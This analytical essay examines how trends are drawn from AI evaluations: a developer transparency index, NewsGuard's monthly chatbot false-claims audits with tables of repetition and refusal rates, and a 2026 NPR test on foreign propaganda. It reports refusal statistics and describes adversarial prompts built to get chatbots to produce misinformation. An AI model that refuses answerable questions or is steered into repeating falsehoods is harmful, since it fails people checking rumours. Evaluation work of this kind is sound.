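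Some indicators became harder to satisfy. A developer used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier. A developer can now list its five largest data sources instead of all of them, and can earn a point by naming the supplier that holds information the developer lacks. The researchers say they made several indicators stricter and updated the set to reflect the current state of AI, but the combined effect of the changes on scores is unknown.

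One way to estimate the effect of changing the indicators would be to score the published 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators. This would work for topics that both sets cover, but not for new topics such as agent protocols, which companies had no reason to mention in 2024.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the average may have fallen because of changes in the indicators, companies, reporting methods or models. Part of their evidence for a real decline is that scores fell for seven of the nine continuing companies. All nine wrote reports in 2024, but two of them did not in 2025.

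Some companies also withheld information they had once disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither disclosed the equivalent in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Mistral replaced its open-weight main model with a closed one.

New indicators can't explain these changes. But Wan and colleagues chose them as examples of companies becoming less open, so they don't show how common such changes were. In most of them, the developer disclosed less about a new model than it had about the earlier one, rather than withdrawing what it had already published.

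The claim that transparency returned to its 2023 level also depends on the sample. The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025, so they kept about 40 percent of their 2024 gain. Large increases at AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of what remained, since the average for the other four fell from 44.5 in 2023 to 38.3 in 2025.

Comparisons between companies are more reliable than the overall trend. Meta and IBM wrote their own reports in both years, and Meta went from 4 points behind IBM to 64 behind. Indicators that were harder for every company would not have produced such a gap. Part of the gap may reflect how carefully IBM answered, because nearly all its disclosures followed the format of the researchers' examples. But Meta's score fell in all three areas of the index, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

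The evidence therefore supports a decline in openness at some large companies, especially Meta, and less willingness to take part in the index, but not a 17-point decline across the industry. The companies that stayed in the index may have become somewhat less open on average, but because the indicators changed, these scores can't measure by how much.

### Three ways to count a refusal

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests how chatbots respond to false claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* described the result as a doubling, and the OECD added it to a database of AI incidents under the title *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in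 One Year* (2025).

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests each chatbot on ten false claims, with three prompts per claim. One prompt is a neutral question, one is worded as if the claim were true, and one is meant to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Testing ten chatbots produces 300 responses. Analysts classify each as a debunk, a repetition of the false claim or a non-response, such as a refusal to answer.

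The same ten products were included in both months, so the comparison was not affected by products being added or removed. But non-responses fell from 31 percent to zero, and the trend depends on how they are counted.

| Measure (%) | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims, out of all prompts | 18 | 35 |
| False claims, out of answered prompts | 26 | 35 |
| False claims and non-responses, out of all prompts | 49 | 35 |

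The middle row excludes refusals. In August 2024 the chatbots answered 69 percent of prompts, so 18 percent of all prompts equals 26 percent of answered prompts.

The first row is the most relevant for someone worried about chatbots spreading falsehoods, because a refusal spreads none. A refusal doesn't help a reader who wants to check a rumour, so the last row is more relevant to them. The chatbots improved on that measure, as correct debunks rose from 51 to 65 percent. The middle row shows how far users could trust the answers they did get.

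NewsGuard's monthly editions had used "fail rate" to mean false claims and non-responses combined. That combined rate fell from 49 to 35 percent, which NewsGuard (2025) reported further down the page in a press release headlined "average fail rate doubles".

The rise from 26 to 35 percent doesn't establish that the chatbots became less accurate. The 2024 chatbots refused some prompts, and these may have been the ones they were most likely to get wrong. Those refusals are missing data, like the scores of retired models, and the same bounds apply. If the chatbots had answered every prompt in August 2024, they would have repeated false claims between 18 and 49 percent of the time.

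The 2025 figure of 35 percent lies inside that range. The figures for the two years would be equal if 55 percent of the refused prompts had produced a false claim, about twice the rate among the prompts the chatbots answered. A rate that high is possible, because chatbots often refused questions about events after their training, but the data can't confirm it or rule it out.

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false claims to a trade-off in which chatbots gained web search and stopped refusing to answer, but began repeating what unreliable sites had published. This trade-off can't explain the largest reported change, which was Perplexity's. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every claim in August 2024, so it had no refusals to replace, yet a year later it repeated false claims 47 percent of the time. Perplexity alone contributed almost 5 points of the average's 17-point rise, while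 Claude stayed at 10 percent.

### Ten new claims every month

NewsGuard chooses new claims for each edition, so the questions differ between editions even if the chatbots are the same. The table gives the results of eleven editions, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Edition | False claims (%) | Non-responses (%) | Combined (%) | False claims among answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
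| July 2024 | 30 | 29 | 59 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 49 | 26 |
| September 2024 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 23 |
| October 2024 | 25 | 22 | 46 | 31 |
| November 2024 | 27 | 18 | 44 | 32 |
| December 2024 | 40 | 22 | 62 | 51 |
| March 2025 | 31 | 11 | 42 | 35 |
| April 2025 | 28 | 13 | 42 | 33 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 40 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 21 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |

The rate of false claims rose between August 2024, which tied for the lowest in the table, and August 2025, which had the second-highest. But it fell from 30 percent in July 2024, when NewsGuard launched the monitor, to 20 percent in July 2025.

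Averaging several editions reduces the influence of any one month. False claims averaged 26 percent in the six editions from 2024 and 29 percent in the five from 2025. Among answered prompts, the rate of false claims fell from 34 to 31 percent. The combined rate of false claims and unanswered prompts fell much more, from 50 to 37 percent.

Changes in the news seem to cause much of the monthly variation. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, attributed June's combined rate of 40 percent to events such as the war between Israel and Iran, when false claims spread faster than corrections. Six of eleven chatbots repeated a claim, which established newspapers had also reported, that flight data showed a Chinese military plane entering Iran. In July the combined rate dropped to 25 percent, and NewsGuard suggested that a quieter news month might be the reason. That 15-point drop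 in one month was slightly larger than the 14-point fall between the two Augusts.

A test with 300 responses is less informative than it seems if they all concern the same ten claims. Suppose the share of chatbots fooled varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 25 points. The choice of ten claims then gives each monthly average a standard error of about 8 points, and the difference between two months one of about 11. The test would need more claims to reduce this error, however many chatbots it included.

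Asking about the same claims every month would remove this variation, but the claims would become easier as fact-checkers published corrections and chatbots with web search found them. NewsGuard could instead ask about some of last month's claims alongside the new ones. If the chatbots did as well as before on the old claims but worse on the new ones, harder claims would be a more likely explanation than worse chatbots.

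The list of chatbots also varied. The March, April, June and July editions of 2025 covered eleven, while the August edition returned to the original ten. Dropping one chatbot can't explain most of the rise from July to August. Even if that chatbot had repeated no false claims in July, the other ten would have averaged only 22 percent that month.

Adding one chatbot can change an index's average. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot gave false answers or non-answers 83 percent of the time in NewsGuard's January 2025 audit. Adding it to ten chatbots that averaged 40 percent on the same measure would raise the average to 44 percent. DeepSeek was among the eleven chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which found false claims in just over 28 percent of responses.

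The model behind a product can change while the product's name stays the same. NewsGuard's list had ChatGPT-4 in 2024 and ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, but gave no version for products such as Copilot, Gemini or Claude. The comparison therefore shows what users of these products received, but not whether any particular model got worse.

The clearest trend is the fall in non-responses, which were between 18 and 31 percent in every 2024 edition in the table and 13 percent or lower in every 2025 edition. The combined rate probably fell too, although the claims were different each time. But the evidence that chatbots became twice as likely to repeat false claims is weak, because it depends on comparing two unusual months.

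### A later test with a better result

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. This test differs in several ways from the August 2025 test in the earlier series, so the two results do not establish that the failure rate fell from 35 to 25 percent.

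NPR chose the six most widely used chatbots in the United States, which left out Inflection and Perplexity, the two with the most false claims in August 2025. The Decoder gives 2025 rates for five of NPR's six. Those five averaged 29 percent that August, compared with 35 percent for all ten chatbots. The choice of chatbots alone could therefore account for a good part of the apparent improvement.

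The NPR test also had no prompts designed to produce misinformation, only a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. Leaving out such prompts can lower the measured rate of false claims. In an April 2026 audit of Mistral's Le Chat in French, NewsGuard found that the chatbot repeated false claims in response to 10 percent of neutral prompts, 70 percent of leading ones and 90 percent of malicious ones, or 57 percent overall. Without the malicious prompts, the overall rate would have been 40 percent. Le Chat did badly in this audit, and the effect could be smaller for other chatbots.

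Some of NPR's stories dated back as far as December 2025, which gave fact-checkers months to respond to them. NewsGuard's June 2025 test, by contrast, used claims that had spread that month.

The scoring may have pushed the result the other way. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it began by correcting the false story, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It counted muddled answers as failures, including some that NewsGuard's analysts might have accepted.

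The earlier test closest in subject matter is NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), which used claims from the Pravda network, a group of sites that spread Russian propaganda. It reported a combined failure rate of 24 percent for ten chatbots, almost the same as NPR's. The similar rates are no evidence of improvement, but they aren't good evidence of stability either, because the two tests used different chatbots, claims and prompts.

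NPR's comparison between products is more reliable than any trend, because NPR asked them all the same questions at about the same time. Chatbots were less likely than the first page of search results to leave a false story unchallenged, while the AI summaries above search results were more likely to.

Repeating NPR's 30 questions next year would not give a reliable trend, because the results would partly reflect corrections to those specific answers. Google said that some of its responses had already been updated, and the queries that NPR shared with Microsoft as failures no longer produced an AI summary. A second test would also need new questions about similar stories.
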